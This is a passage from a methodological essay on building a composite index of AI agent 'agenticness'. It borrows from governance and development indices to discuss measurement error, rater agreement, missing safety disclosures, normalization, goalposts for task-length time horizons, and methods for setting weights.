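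Høyland, Moene and Willumsen applied a version of the WGI method to the Doing Business index and found, as Ravallion reports, that Saudi Arabia, ranked 23rd, could plausibly have been anywhere from 12th to 63rd. The index could identify the best and worst performers but not sort the countries in between. They suggested publishing a few groups of countries instead of exact ranks. An agenticness index with three or four sources could probably sort agents into groups at best.

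The World Bank's team revised the WGI in December 2025. They added three household surveys and removed three sources, two of them because a single government had produced them. They also dropped 27 political indicators, mostly because evidence linking them to economic outcomes was weak, the concepts were too broad, or governments had little control over them. Each source's error variance, and therefore its relative weight, now stays the same from year to year, while the world average can change. The earlier model fixed that average at zero every year, so scores couldn't show a worldwide improvement. The same flaw would be worse in an AI index. If the average agent always scored zero, an agent whose abilities hadn't changed would lose points whenever its competitors improved.

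The team left out one source at a time, and the new scores correlated with the full ones at between 0.96 and 1.00. This suggests that no single source has much effect on the overall pattern of scores, though Ravallion warns that correlations this high can hide sizeable changes in rank. Switching the Doing Business index to a different weighting method gave a correlation of 0.982 with the original, but one country fell from about 50th place to 80th.

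### Whether the indicators measure what their names say

Margins of error describe how noisy a measurement is, not whether it measures the right thing, which is called construct validity. Thomas (2009), in *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, argues that the WGI's builders never established construct validity, and that researchers may be relying on the wrong data rather than on poor data. Establishing it requires a clear definition rooted in theory, correlations with the things that theory links to the concept, and no correlation with the things it doesn't. Thomas considers some of the WGI's concepts poorly defined, and asks why the model treats perceptions as noisy signals of something else.

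Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2009), in *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"*, reply that scholars have no agreed definition of governance, so waiting for one would stop anybody from measuring it. They also object to choosing measures by how well they correlate with variables that a theory links to the concept. Suppose someone theorizes that countries early in the alphabet are less corrupt. The WGI's corruption score has a correlation of −0.06 with a country's alphabetical rank, while the alphabetical rank of its three-letter code has a correlation of 0.85, so by this standard the code's rank would be the better measure of corruption.

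The worry behind the example applies to AI, although the example itself is deliberately silly and mostly shows that a bad theory makes a bad test. Chan and colleagues argue that more agentic systems bring particular harms. If a builder picked the components that best predicted harm, the index would automatically confirm that claim, so nobody could use it to test the claim. A builder can avoid this by choosing components from the definition and only then checking how they relate to harm. Thomas's demand for a clear definition is harder to dismiss. The definition affects more than wording, since a welding robot can be a middling agent on one list of components and no agent at all on another.

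In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?*, Langbein and Knack (2010) ran factor and path analyses on the six indicators and concluded that all six appear to measure the same broad concept. In *Response to: "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None"*, Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010) compare the indicators to education and earnings, which are correlated either because education raises earnings or because clever people get more of both. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right, and it certainly doesn't show that data on schooling and pay are invalid. Similarly, a lack of democratic accountability might cause corruption, or a third factor might drive both.

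They are right about the statistics, but if correlations can't show that the six indicators measure one thing, correlations can't show that they measure six different things either. The definitions have to establish that. The 2025 revision makes the indicators a little harder to tell apart, because one survey question can now count toward two of them, which mechanically raises the correlation between the two. An AI index can avoid this added correlation by using each test result for only one component, though the components may still be correlated for other reasons.

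### Errors in the underlying data

Even a well-defined component will be scored unreliably if its data are poor. Wolff, Chong and Auffhammer used later revisions of HDI data to estimate the error in the published values. According to Ravallion, their standard deviations range from 0.03 for the United States to 0.11 for Niger, on a 0-to-1 index. A 90% range for Niger would be about 0.36 wide. UNDP sorts countries into development groups using cut-off scores, and an error of that size could easily put a country in the wrong group.

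The data are least accurate for poorer countries, which are the index's main focus. Something similar may be true of AI agents. Outsiders can test a popular consumer agent as often as they like, but an agent that runs inside a company's accounts department may be more consequential and much harder to examine.

The World Bank's Doing Business index relied on about 8,000 local informants. A 2008 World Bank evaluation found 2,200 corrections to the data originally posted in 2007, which moved 48 countries by ten or more places. Deliberate interference was a worse problem, and the World Bank discontinued the index in 2021 after reviews found improper changes to several countries' data. Publishing the raw inputs and a log of every change would make both kinds of alteration easier to spot.

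### Whether two raters would give the same score

When scores come from judgement, the most direct way to check them is to compare raters. The World Bank and the African Development Bank use the same questionnaire to rate African countries' policies and institutions. Ravallion reports that the correlation between their governance ratings was 0.67 for 2005 and 0.87 for 2009. Some of that agreement may not be independent, because the banks may have influenced each other. Correlation also doesn't measure differences in level, so it could be perfect even if one bank always scored a full point higher than the other.

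Staufer and colleagues offer some evidence on how well raters agree about AI agents. Seven of them filled in the 2025 AI Agent Index, each covering certain fields for all 30 products so that one person applied the same standard to them all. At least one other annotator then reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%) and resolved them by discussion. This low rate probably overstates how well raters would agree on agenticness, because the reviewers checked existing answers instead of scoring from scratch, and many fields record facts, such as a product's price or where its developer is incorporated.

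Raw agreement can also make a scale look more reliable than it is if most systems get the same level. Suppose two raters score 30 agents for autonomy and agree on 21, or 70%. Each rater puts 18 agents at level 3, six at level 2 and six at level 4. If they had assigned levels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 44% of the time (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this chance agreement: (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.46. So the raters achieved a bit less than half of the possible improvement over chance. A weighted version for ordered levels counts a one-level disagreement as less serious than a three-level one.

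Some disagreement about AI agents comes from the products and not from the raters. Staufer and colleagues describe autonomy with the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, on which the user directs everything at level 1 and only observes at level 5. They often had to give a range:

| Product | Autonomy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 |
| Perplexity Comet, a browser agent | 4–5 |
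| HubSpot Breeze, while a customer designs an agent | 1–3 |
| HubSpot Breeze, once the agent runs on automatic triggers | 5 |

Two raters could correctly give Breeze different scores, such as 2 and 5, if they are scoring different uses of it. The solution is to score each use separately, because an unobserved components model would treat the gap as measurement error and shrink the result toward the average. Raters also need to use the same scale. Staufer and colleagues equate level 2 on this scale with level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, so "autonomy: 3" is ambiguous unless the scale is named.

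A pilot study could settle much of this before anyone publishes a ranking. Several people would independently score the same configurations from the same evidence, and the builder would rewrite any level they kept disagreeing about. The builder could also use their scores to estimate the error variances for the model, which a lone rater like Presgraves cannot do.

### What developers leave out

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields in the AI Agent Index, about 17%. The gaps are concentrated in how agents interact with websites and other software, and in safety. Among the eight safety fields for each product, more than half are blank:

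| Type of agent | Safety fields with no information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow agents | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat applications with agentic tools | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All 30 products | 135 of 240 | 56% |

Anthropic's Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's product each have it in one. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments. Developers disclose more about autonomy than about safety, which helps an agenticness index. But the team ran no tests, so this information is mostly what companies write about their own products.

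How to treat a blank depends on why it is there. The OECD Handbook distinguishes three cases, which look like this for an agent's safety test results:

- **Missing completely at random.** The blanks have nothing to do with the results or with anything else about the product. An annotator might lose a few files, for instance.
- **Missing at random.** The blanks depend on something else that the builder can observe. Enterprise developers might publish less than chat developers, while within each group, developers with good and bad results publish equally often. A builder can then estimate the missing values from similar products.
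- **Not missing at random.** The blanks depend on the missing values themselves. The Handbook's example is that high-income households are less likely to report their income. For AI, it would be developers withholding results because they are bad.

The table rules out the most convenient case, at least for these fields, because the blanks clearly vary with the type of agent. As the Handbook warns, no statistical test can detect the third case, since that would require the missing values, but there are good reasons to suspect it. A company usually sees its test results before it decides whether to publish them. Nine of the 30 products report capability benchmark results, often without matching safety disclosures, and 25 disclose no internal safety results. Some of these blanks surely have innocent causes. A firm may never have run the tests, or may leave safeguards to the customers who configure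 its agents. For autonomy, the bias may run the other way, because companies like to advertise how much their agents can do alone. A blank there could mean that the agent can do little alone.

Filling gaps with an average can bias scores when the data are not missing at random. Suppose ten developers measure how often their agents finish a task without human help. Six average 80% and publish their results, while four average 50% and don't. If the builder gives each developer that didn't publish the published average, the overall average is 80% instead of 68%, and those four developers' scores rise by an average of 30 points. Leaving them out of the index avoids the false scores but keeps the inflated average. The Handbook prefers multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values to show the uncertainty, but the standard versions also assume that the data are missing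 at random.

The WGI also fill gaps between a source's readings by carrying the last one forward. Jiang and colleagues found that omitting this step barely changes the scores but raises the average standard errors by 3% to 8%. This method works because perceptions of governments change slowly. It would suit AI agents badly, because 24 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index launched or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025.

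Builders should also distinguish features that are absent from features they could find no information about. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" when they confirmed that a feature is absent. For example, four agents have no documented way to stop them, but they may still have one. An index that scored both entries as zero would treat poor documentation as a missing feature.

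When a component is missing, the safest treatment is to calculate the score twice, using the lowest and then the highest value it could take. With four equally weighted components scored from 0 to 5, one missing value gives a range 1.25 points wide. That is wider than the gap between ChatGPT-3.5 and a Waymo car, whose averages on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels are 1 point apart.

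## Putting components on a common scale

An index builder might record an agent's autonomy as a level from 0 to 5, its task length in hours and its running cost in dollars. Adding the raw numbers would make the ranking depend on the units, since a two-hour task would add 2 if measured in hours but 120 if measured in minutes. Normalization removes this dependence, but it also sets how much a given improvement on each component counts toward the index. It is therefore part of the weighting, often without anyone noticing.

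### Five ways to rescale a component

The OECD Handbook lists nine methods, some of which suit only time series or opinion surveys. The five below are the most relevant to AI agents. In the formulas, r is the raw result and x is the normalized score.

| Method | Formula | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | x = position in the list | Extreme values have no special effect | The size of every gap disappears |
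| Z-score | x = (r − mean) / standard deviation | Every component has the same average and spread | One exceptional result can carry a system's total |
| Min-max | x = (r − min) / (max − min) | Every component runs from 0 to 1 | One extreme value squeezes the rest together |
| Distance to a reference | x = r / reference value | Ratios between systems survive | It needs a true zero and a sensible reference |
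| Categorical scale | x = points for the band containing r | Small errors within a band don't matter | Small differences at a boundary matter a lot |

The Handbook tries them all on the average years of schooling in 23 countries. Here are five of those countries, with the best country as the reference:

| Country | Years | Rank (23 is best) | Z-score | Min-max | Share of best | Category points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
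| United States | 12.0 | 23 | 1.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Canada | 11.6 | 20 | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 80 |
| Sweden | 11.4 | 19 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 60 |
| Finland | 10.0 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 60 |
| Singapore | 7.1 | 1 | −1.58 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0 |

Singapore has 59% as many years of schooling as the United States but gets 0 under min-max, because min-max measures the distance from the lowest value. The categorical scale scores Canada and Sweden 20 points apart, though they differ by 0.2 years, and gives Sweden and Finland the same score, though they differ by 1.4 years. Ranking also ignores the size of the gap between countries. Norway is one place behind the United States with 0.1 fewer years of schooling, and Austria is one place behind Hungary with 0.7 fewer.

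Extreme values are a serious problem for min-max. Suppose nine agents connect to between 2 and 20 tools each, and a tenth connects to 500. The tenth agent gets 1 and none of the others gets more than 0.04. The Environmental Sustainability Index trims extreme values, lowering any above the 97.5th percentile to that percentile and raising any below the 2.5th to that one. This works for a long list of countries, but in a list of 30 agents the 97.5th percentile falls between the top two values, so trimming would bring the extreme value only part of the way down. Chojecki uses a logarithm when scoring the number of tool categories an agent has, so each extra category adds less than the one before.

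Min-max can also exaggerate small differences. If every agent in an index calls tools correctly between 96% and 98% of the time, min-max stretches those two percentage points over the range from 0 to 1. The two points then count as much in the index as the gap between the least and most autonomous agents.

Dividing by a reference value makes sense only if zero means "none". In one of the Handbook's examples, a composite combines temperature and humidity for two countries, with each value divided by the leading country's. One country's score rises very slightly from one year to the next if temperatures are in Celsius, but falls very slightly if the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. Levels of autonomy have the same problem. On a scale from 0 to 5, level 4 looks like twice level 2, but if the builder renumbers the levels from 1 to 6, the ratio becomes 5 to 3.

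Sometimes it is best not to normalize the data. The components of the e-Business Readiness index are all percentages of firms that have a particular technology, and the Handbook says that normalizing them would only lose information.

### How rescaling changes the weights

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's components all run from 0 to 5, so they may seem to need no normalization either. An equally weighted average of the raw levels gives the Waymo car 3.50 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.25. Waymo is one level higher on both autonomy and efficacy, one level lower on generality, and tied on goal complexity.

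Min-max scaling can take each component's minimum and maximum from the four systems in the table. Efficacy runs from 1 to 4, and the other components each have a range of two levels. A one-level lead therefore becomes 1/3 on efficacy and 1/2 on any other component. Waymo's net lead across the components is 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/3, which is 0.083 when divided by the four components. Waymo still leads, by 0.875 to 0.792.

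Removing AlphaGo from the comparison erases Waymo's lead over Claude. Both systems dominate AlphaGo, so it should not affect which of them ranks as more agentic. But AlphaGo had the lowest level on efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so those ranges shrink without it. One level of efficacy is now worth 1/2, and one level of generality is worth 1. Waymo's net lead becomes 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, and the two systems tie at 0.75.

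The nominal weights were a quarter each throughout. The table shows the weights on the raw levels that would give the same ranking:

| Component | Raw levels | Min-max, four systems | Min-max, without AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 25% | 27% | 17% |
| Efficacy | 25% | 18% | 17% |
| Goal complexity | 25% | 27% | 33% |
| Generality | 25% | 27% | 33% |

Dropping AlphaGo, an obsolete Go program, moves a third of autonomy's weight to other components. Z-scores are less sensitive in this case, but Waymo's average lead over Claude still falls from 0.28 to 0.08 (using the population standard deviation).

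This is awkward for leaderboards, where systems come and go every month. Developers could also exploit it. A developer whose agent trails on generality could enter a second, deliberately narrow product. That would stretch the range of generality and make each level count for less, so the developer's main product would gain on its rivals without improving.

### Fixed goalposts

The usual remedy is to fix the minimum and maximum, or goalposts, in advance. With goalposts of 0 and 5 on every component, Waymo scores 0.70 and Claude 0.65 whether or not AlphaGo is on the list, because each score depends only on the system's own levels.

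The HDI works this way. UNDP used these goalposts in its 2025 report:

| Measurement | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 |
| National income per head | $100 | $75,000 |

The income figures are in dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. A country with a life expectancy of 72 scores (72 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.80, and that score would stay the same even if every other country's life expectancy changed. UNDP has a reason for each minimum and maximum. For example, the maximum of 18 years of schooling is about how long it takes to reach a master's degree in most countries.

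Fixed goalposts still affect the weights, but they do so openly and consistently. One extra year of life adds 1/65 to the life expectancy score. If UNDP had chosen a minimum of 40 instead of 20, an extra year would add 1/45, which is 44% more. An index's designers therefore need to justify its goalposts as carefully as its weights.

For income, UNDP takes logarithms before applying the min-max formula:

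x = (ln r − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

Under this formula, each doubling of income adds about 0.10 to the score, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 per person counts as much as going from $30,000 to $60,000. The logarithm reflects the idea that an extra $1,000 does far more for people who have little. A country with an income of $10,000 per person scores 0.70, compared with 0.13 if the formula didn't use the logarithm.

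### A logarithmic scale for task length

Task length raises the same question for AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

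ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. α is higher for more capable models, and β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β. If t is in minutes and a model has α = 6 and β = 1, its horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes.

As METR points out, a two-hour time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. In an agenticness index, the time horizon therefore belongs under goal complexity rather than autonomy.

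*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon of any public model in November 2026 was 27 hours. Suppose a builder sets the goalposts at 1 minute and 27 hours. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes, and METR puts GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Time horizon | Linear score | Logarithmic score |
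|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes (GPT-4) | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| 1 hour | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 16 hours | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 27 hours | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the linear scale, the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 adds 0.08 to the task-length score, while going from 16 to 27 hours adds 0.41. On the logarithmic scale, the same changes add 0.48 and 0.07. The choice of scale matters more than most plausible changes to the component's weight. With a linear scale, task length would separate the few newest models from each other but add little to the scores of the rest.

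The logarithm seems better here, partly because errors in time horizons tend to be proportional. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with an estimated horizon of 10 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from 4.3 to 23 hours. Its linear score would range from 0.16 to 0.85, but its logarithmic score only from 0.75 to 0.98.

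But logarithmic scores are sensitive to the lower goalpost. If the builder starts the scale at 1 second instead of 1 minute, the logarithmic score for a one-hour horizon rises from 0.55 to 0.71, while the linear score stays at 0.04. Few people care much about one-second tasks, so a builder could easily set this goalpost without much thought.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found a roughly steady rise, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and add 0.31 to the logarithmic score. A builder could use their fitted curve to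 convert time to difficulty before normalizing, but would need to check it regularly, because Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could bend again for longer tasks.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly, in *General capability*, that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. Measuring how fast AI improves would require such a scale. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. If Lewis is right, no normalization formula can recover the true distances between agents. Ranks have the same problem, because adding them up treats the gaps between adjacent ranks as equal. An index builder can still say how much each step should count and why, as UNDP does for income.

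### When the best systems pass the maximum

Fixed goalposts work well for life expectancy because it changes slowly. But time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues. At that rate, the best public model could have a 54-hour horizon within four months, and if the maximum stays at 27 hours, the formula would give it a score above 1.

UNDP caps such scores at 1, so a country with an income of $100,000 a head scores no higher on income than one with $75,000. That is defensible if income beyond some point does little for human development. Chojecki caps scores at both ends, which is harder to defend for agents. An agent that can do a week's work is surely more agentic than one that can do only a day's, and regulators most need to tell the most capable agents apart. The lower cap means that an agent that only matches Chojecki's baseline on one component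 scores 0 on that component, and therefore 0 on the whole index.

The alternative is to set the maximum above what current models can reach. A maximum of 2,000 hours, about a working year, would last nearly two years at the current pace. But widening the range has the same effect as adding AlphaGo did. On the logarithmic scale, each doubling would add 0.06 instead of 0.09, so task length would count for about a third less in the index unless the builder raised its weight. The one-hour model's score would drop from 0.55 to 0.35 even though its abilities hadn't changed.

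A third option is to update the scale's range from time to time and recalculate the old scores. The Handbook treats recalculation as necessary for comparability whenever new data change the minimum or maximum. Updating the range is probably the best policy for an agenticness index, provided that the builder gives each revision a version number and publishes the raw results so that anyone can redo the arithmetic.

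Changing the tests is harder to undo. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates were generally within the old margins of error. Some of the other 19 models were no longer publicly available, and very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. By May, the best models it had measured were close to the limits of the tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

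A 27-hour horizon from November 2026 and a 4-minute horizon for GPT-4 therefore come from different sets of tasks. If index builders put both on one scale, they should note that the tasks changed and ideally test a few models on both sets to measure how much their scores differ. They can do this only while developers keep the older models available.

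## Choosing the weights

Once autonomy and time horizon are on the same scale, a builder still has to decide how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. In a weighted sum, the weights determine this trade-off. But the experts who help set the weights usually judge how important each component is, which is a different question.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

Suppose an index gives equal weight to autonomy and time horizon. Autonomy runs from level 0 to level 5, so each level adds 0.2 to the autonomy score. Time horizon is scored on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 27 hours. An agent that drops one level of autonomy keeps the same total if its time horizon becomes 4.4 times as long, for example from 1 hour to 4.4 hours. If autonomy has twice the weight of time horizon, the horizon has to become 19 times as long, which is probably not what someone means by calling autonomy "twice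 as important".

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, derive the general rule. For a weighted sum, the amount of component 2 that makes up for losing one unit of component 1 is:

(w₁ / w₂) × (s₁ / s₂)

The ratio of two components' weights is the rate of exchange between them only if a one-unit rise in either raw measurement raises its normalized score by the same amount. Otherwise the normalization matters just as much as the weights. Decancq and Lugo examined the Human Development Index when it was a plain average of its three parts, with income on a logarithmic scale. They calculate that an extra year of life counted as much as nearly $7,000 of income per head in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire, though the weights were the same for both countries.

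An expert who rates the importance of autonomy before the builder has fixed the goalposts therefore can't know how that rating will affect the index. A component's weight can also differ from its importance because its influence on the final ranking depends partly on how much it varies and what it correlates with. *COIN Tool* (Saisana, Becker and colleagues, 2017) describes the European Commission's spreadsheet for index builders, which includes a step that adjusts the weights to bring each component's influence closer to its intended importance.

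### Where weights come from

Decancq and Lugo sort the usual methods into three classes:

| Class | Method | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven | Frequency | How common each shortfall is, with rare ones usually counting for more |
| Data-driven | Statistical | Correlations between the components |
| Data-driven | Most favorable | Whatever gives each country or person its best score |
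| Normative | Equal or arbitrary | The builder's decision |
| Normative | Expert opinion | The judgement of a panel |
| Normative | Price-based | Market prices, or estimates of what people would pay |
| Hybrid | Stated preference | A survey of the people whom the index describes |
| Hybrid | Hedonic | How strongly each component predicts people's satisfaction with life |

Data-driven methods base the weights on facts, but as David Hume pointed out, we can't work out what to value from facts alone. Normative methods avoid this problem, but someone has to decide whose values count, and everyone else gets an index based on values they may not share.

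The first objection also applies to agenticness, although agenticness is less obviously a matter of values than a good life is. If companies released a hundred new chatbots tomorrow, the correlations between components would change, and so would any data-driven weights, even though what it means for a system to be agentic would stay the same.

The choice of weights can greatly change a ranking. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study of the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas. Depending on the weights, 134 areas could come first and 150 could come last, and 59 were in both groups.

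### Equal weights

Equal weighting is the most common choice. Some builders defend it as simple, some believe the components are equally important, and others say they have no good basis for anything else. The last defense is weaker than it sounds, because equal weights still imply a trade-off rate between every pair of components and a weight of zero for everything the builder left out.

The effect of equal weights also depends on how the builder divides the subject into components. If Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality were split into two components, one for the range of subjects and one for the range of tasks, its share of an equally weighted index would rise from 25% to 40%. On the Autonomous Agency Scale, social and creative agency together count for twice as much as goal formation because they are two of the seven components. Presgraves concedes that nobody has shown that the seven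 deserve equal weight.

In *Setting weights for aggregate indices*, Chowdhury and Squire (2006) compared equal weights with expert opinion. They asked researchers from 60 countries to rate each component of the HDI from 0 to 10, and the average ratings were not statistically different from equal weights. For the Commitment to Development Index, which compares rich countries' policies toward poor ones, some of the experts' weights differed from equal weights, but not enough to change the country rankings significantly.

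This gives some support to the HDI's equal weights, but it answers only part of the criticism. A researcher who gives both health and income a 9 hasn't said how many dollars a year of life is worth. And the average could be close to equal weights even if half the group cared mostly about health and the other half mostly about income.

### Dividing up a budget of points

In the budget allocation process, each expert gets 100 points to divide among the components, and the average allocation becomes the weights. Some builders then show the experts the results and repeat the exercise until the answers converge. The method is quick and easy to explain. Unlike rating each component from 0 to 10, it also makes experts trade components off against each other, since giving more points to autonomy leaves fewer for the rest.

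The OECD Handbook recommends choosing experts on the whole subject, such as biodiversity, instead of specialists in a single component, such as birds. For agenticness, weights from a panel of robotics engineers and chatbot designers might mostly reflect which group was larger. The method also tends to produce inconsistent answers with more than about ten components, so Chojecki's index would be at that limit.

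Experts may also give points to whatever they think needs attention. In the Handbook's example, an expert who feels that governments have neglected ozone emissions gives them more weight. A safety researcher worried about unsupervised agents could similarly put 70 points on autonomy. That weight would make sense in an index of how much oversight an agent needs, but not necessarily in an index of how agentic it is.

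### Comparing components in pairs

The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed, replaces one hard question with several easier ones. It works like this:

1. For each pair of components, the expert says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9.
2. The analyst enters the answers in a matrix. If autonomy is twice as important as goal complexity, the opposite entry is 1/2.
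3. The analyst calculates the weights from the matrix.
4. A consistency ratio shows how well the answers fit together.

Suppose an expert compares three components of agenticness and says that autonomy is twice as important as goal complexity and four times as important as generality, and that goal complexity is three times as important as generality.

| | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality | Weight |
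|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Goal complexity | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |
| Generality | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.12 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, rescaled to add up to 1. They satisfy Aw = λw, where A is the matrix, w is the list of weights and λ is the largest number for which this is possible. If the answers were perfectly consistent, every entry would be the ratio of two weights, and λ would equal the number of components. *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) mentions a simpler approximation, which is to divide each entry by its column total and then average each row. Here that gives the same weights to two decimal places.

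The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent, because 2 × 3 is 6, not 4, so λ is 3.018 instead of 3. The consistency index is (3.018 − 3) / (3 − 1), or 0.009. Dividing it by 0.58, the typical value for random three-by-three matrices, gives a consistency ratio of 0.016. The usual rule of thumb is to accept anything below 0.1. If the expert had said that autonomy was only 2 times as important as generality, the ratio would be 0.12, and the analyst would probably ask the expert to review the answers. If the expert had given circular answers by calling generality 4 times as important as autonomy, the ratio would be above 1.

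Three components require three comparisons, while Presgraves's seven would require 21 and Chojecki's ten would require 45. The extra comparisons make the weights less sensitive to any one mistake, but the expert is still judging importance in the abstract. A low consistency ratio doesn't show that the weights are right, since an expert's judgments can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

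This matters for recent attempts to automate the process. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) uses a language model to simulate a panel of experts and compare ten criteria for judging cybersecurity training environments. It prompts the model to check that the consistency ratio is below 0.10. A model that follows this instruction will produce a consistent matrix whether or not real experts would agree with it. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) goes further and calculates the comparisons from statistical distances. These comparisons are consistent by design, so the ratio can't reveal errors of judgement.

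The usual way to combine several experts' matrices is to take the geometric mean of each entry. If one expert thinks autonomy is 4 times as important as generality and another thinks the reverse, the combined entry is √(4 × 1/4), or 1. In the combined matrix, the two components are equally important, which neither expert believes.

### Inferring weights from choices

Conjoint analysis starts from whole systems. Respondents see descriptions of two or more alternatives and choose between them, and the analyst works out which weights best explain the choices. In a common version, each system gets a value V = b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ, and the chance that someone picks system A over system B is:

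1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A))

The analyst estimates the b's and rescales them to add up to 1. If one level of autonomy has a b of 0.6 and one level of generality has a b of 0.3, respondents treat two levels of generality as equivalent to one of autonomy. A weighted sum needs this exchange rate, and the analyst gets it without asking respondents how important each attribute is. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses a choice experiment to study people's preferences among ethical principles for AI because the method suits trade-offs between competing attributes.

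*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) shows what such a study involves. The researchers asked 1,163 Americans to choose, 13 times each, which of two artificial beings would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings varied on 11 features, but each participant saw only seven features, to keep the task manageable. Being autonomous "to a great extent" instead of "not at all" made a being 10.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Acting on moral judgments to a great extent added 23.7 points.

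These numbers can't serve as weights for agenticness, since the question was about moral concern, and a highly agentic system could arouse very little of that. But the same design would work for agenticness. Most features had three levels, so the results also give the size of each step. Going from "not at all" to "somewhat" autonomous added 6.2 points, and going from there to "a great extent" added another 4.4. For expressing emotions, the steps were 10.1 and 12.0. Differences this small may be noise, but a similar study with enough participants could test whether the steps between levels of autonomy are equal, as index builders normally assume.

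Conjoint analysis is more demanding than the other survey methods. It needs many respondents and a formula for how people combine features, and the usual formula assumes that a high score on one feature can offset a low score on another. Respondents also make only hypothetical choices. Ladak and colleagues add that a word like "somewhat" might mean something different for each feature, which makes it harder to compare effects across features.

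### Asking the public

Opinion polls usually ask how concerned people are about each issue, because dividing 100 points among several indicators is hard to do in a poll. For agenticness, asking about either concern or importance could be misleading. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) reports that people rated agency as substantially less important than five other dimensions of how AI should ideally function, probably because they prefer AI with less agency. If an index builder asked "how important is autonomy?", people who dislike autonomous machines might likewise give it a low weight. The most autonomous agents would then score lower on agenticness because the public is wary of them.

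A more indirect approach would borrow from the hedonic method, in which economists regress people's life satisfaction on health, income and so on, and use the coefficients as weights. A builder could ask people how agentic various systems seem overall and regress those ratings on the component scores. Participants in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities on agency, but the study treats agency as a faculty of mind, which is not quite the same as working without supervision. Fourteen systems would also be too few to estimate four weights with much precision, and the index would reflect people's mistakes about what the systems can do.

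### Letting correlations decide

Principal components analysis looks for combinations of the components that account for as much of the variation between systems as possible. The OECD Handbook demonstrates it, together with the closely related factor analysis, on the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators of countries' technological progress. With data from 23 countries, the steps are:

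1. Check that the indicators are correlated. If they aren't, the method can't produce weights.
2. Keep the few combinations, or factors, that explain most of the variation. Here four factors explain 87% of it.
3. Rotate the factors, which means re-expressing them so that each indicator belongs mainly to one.
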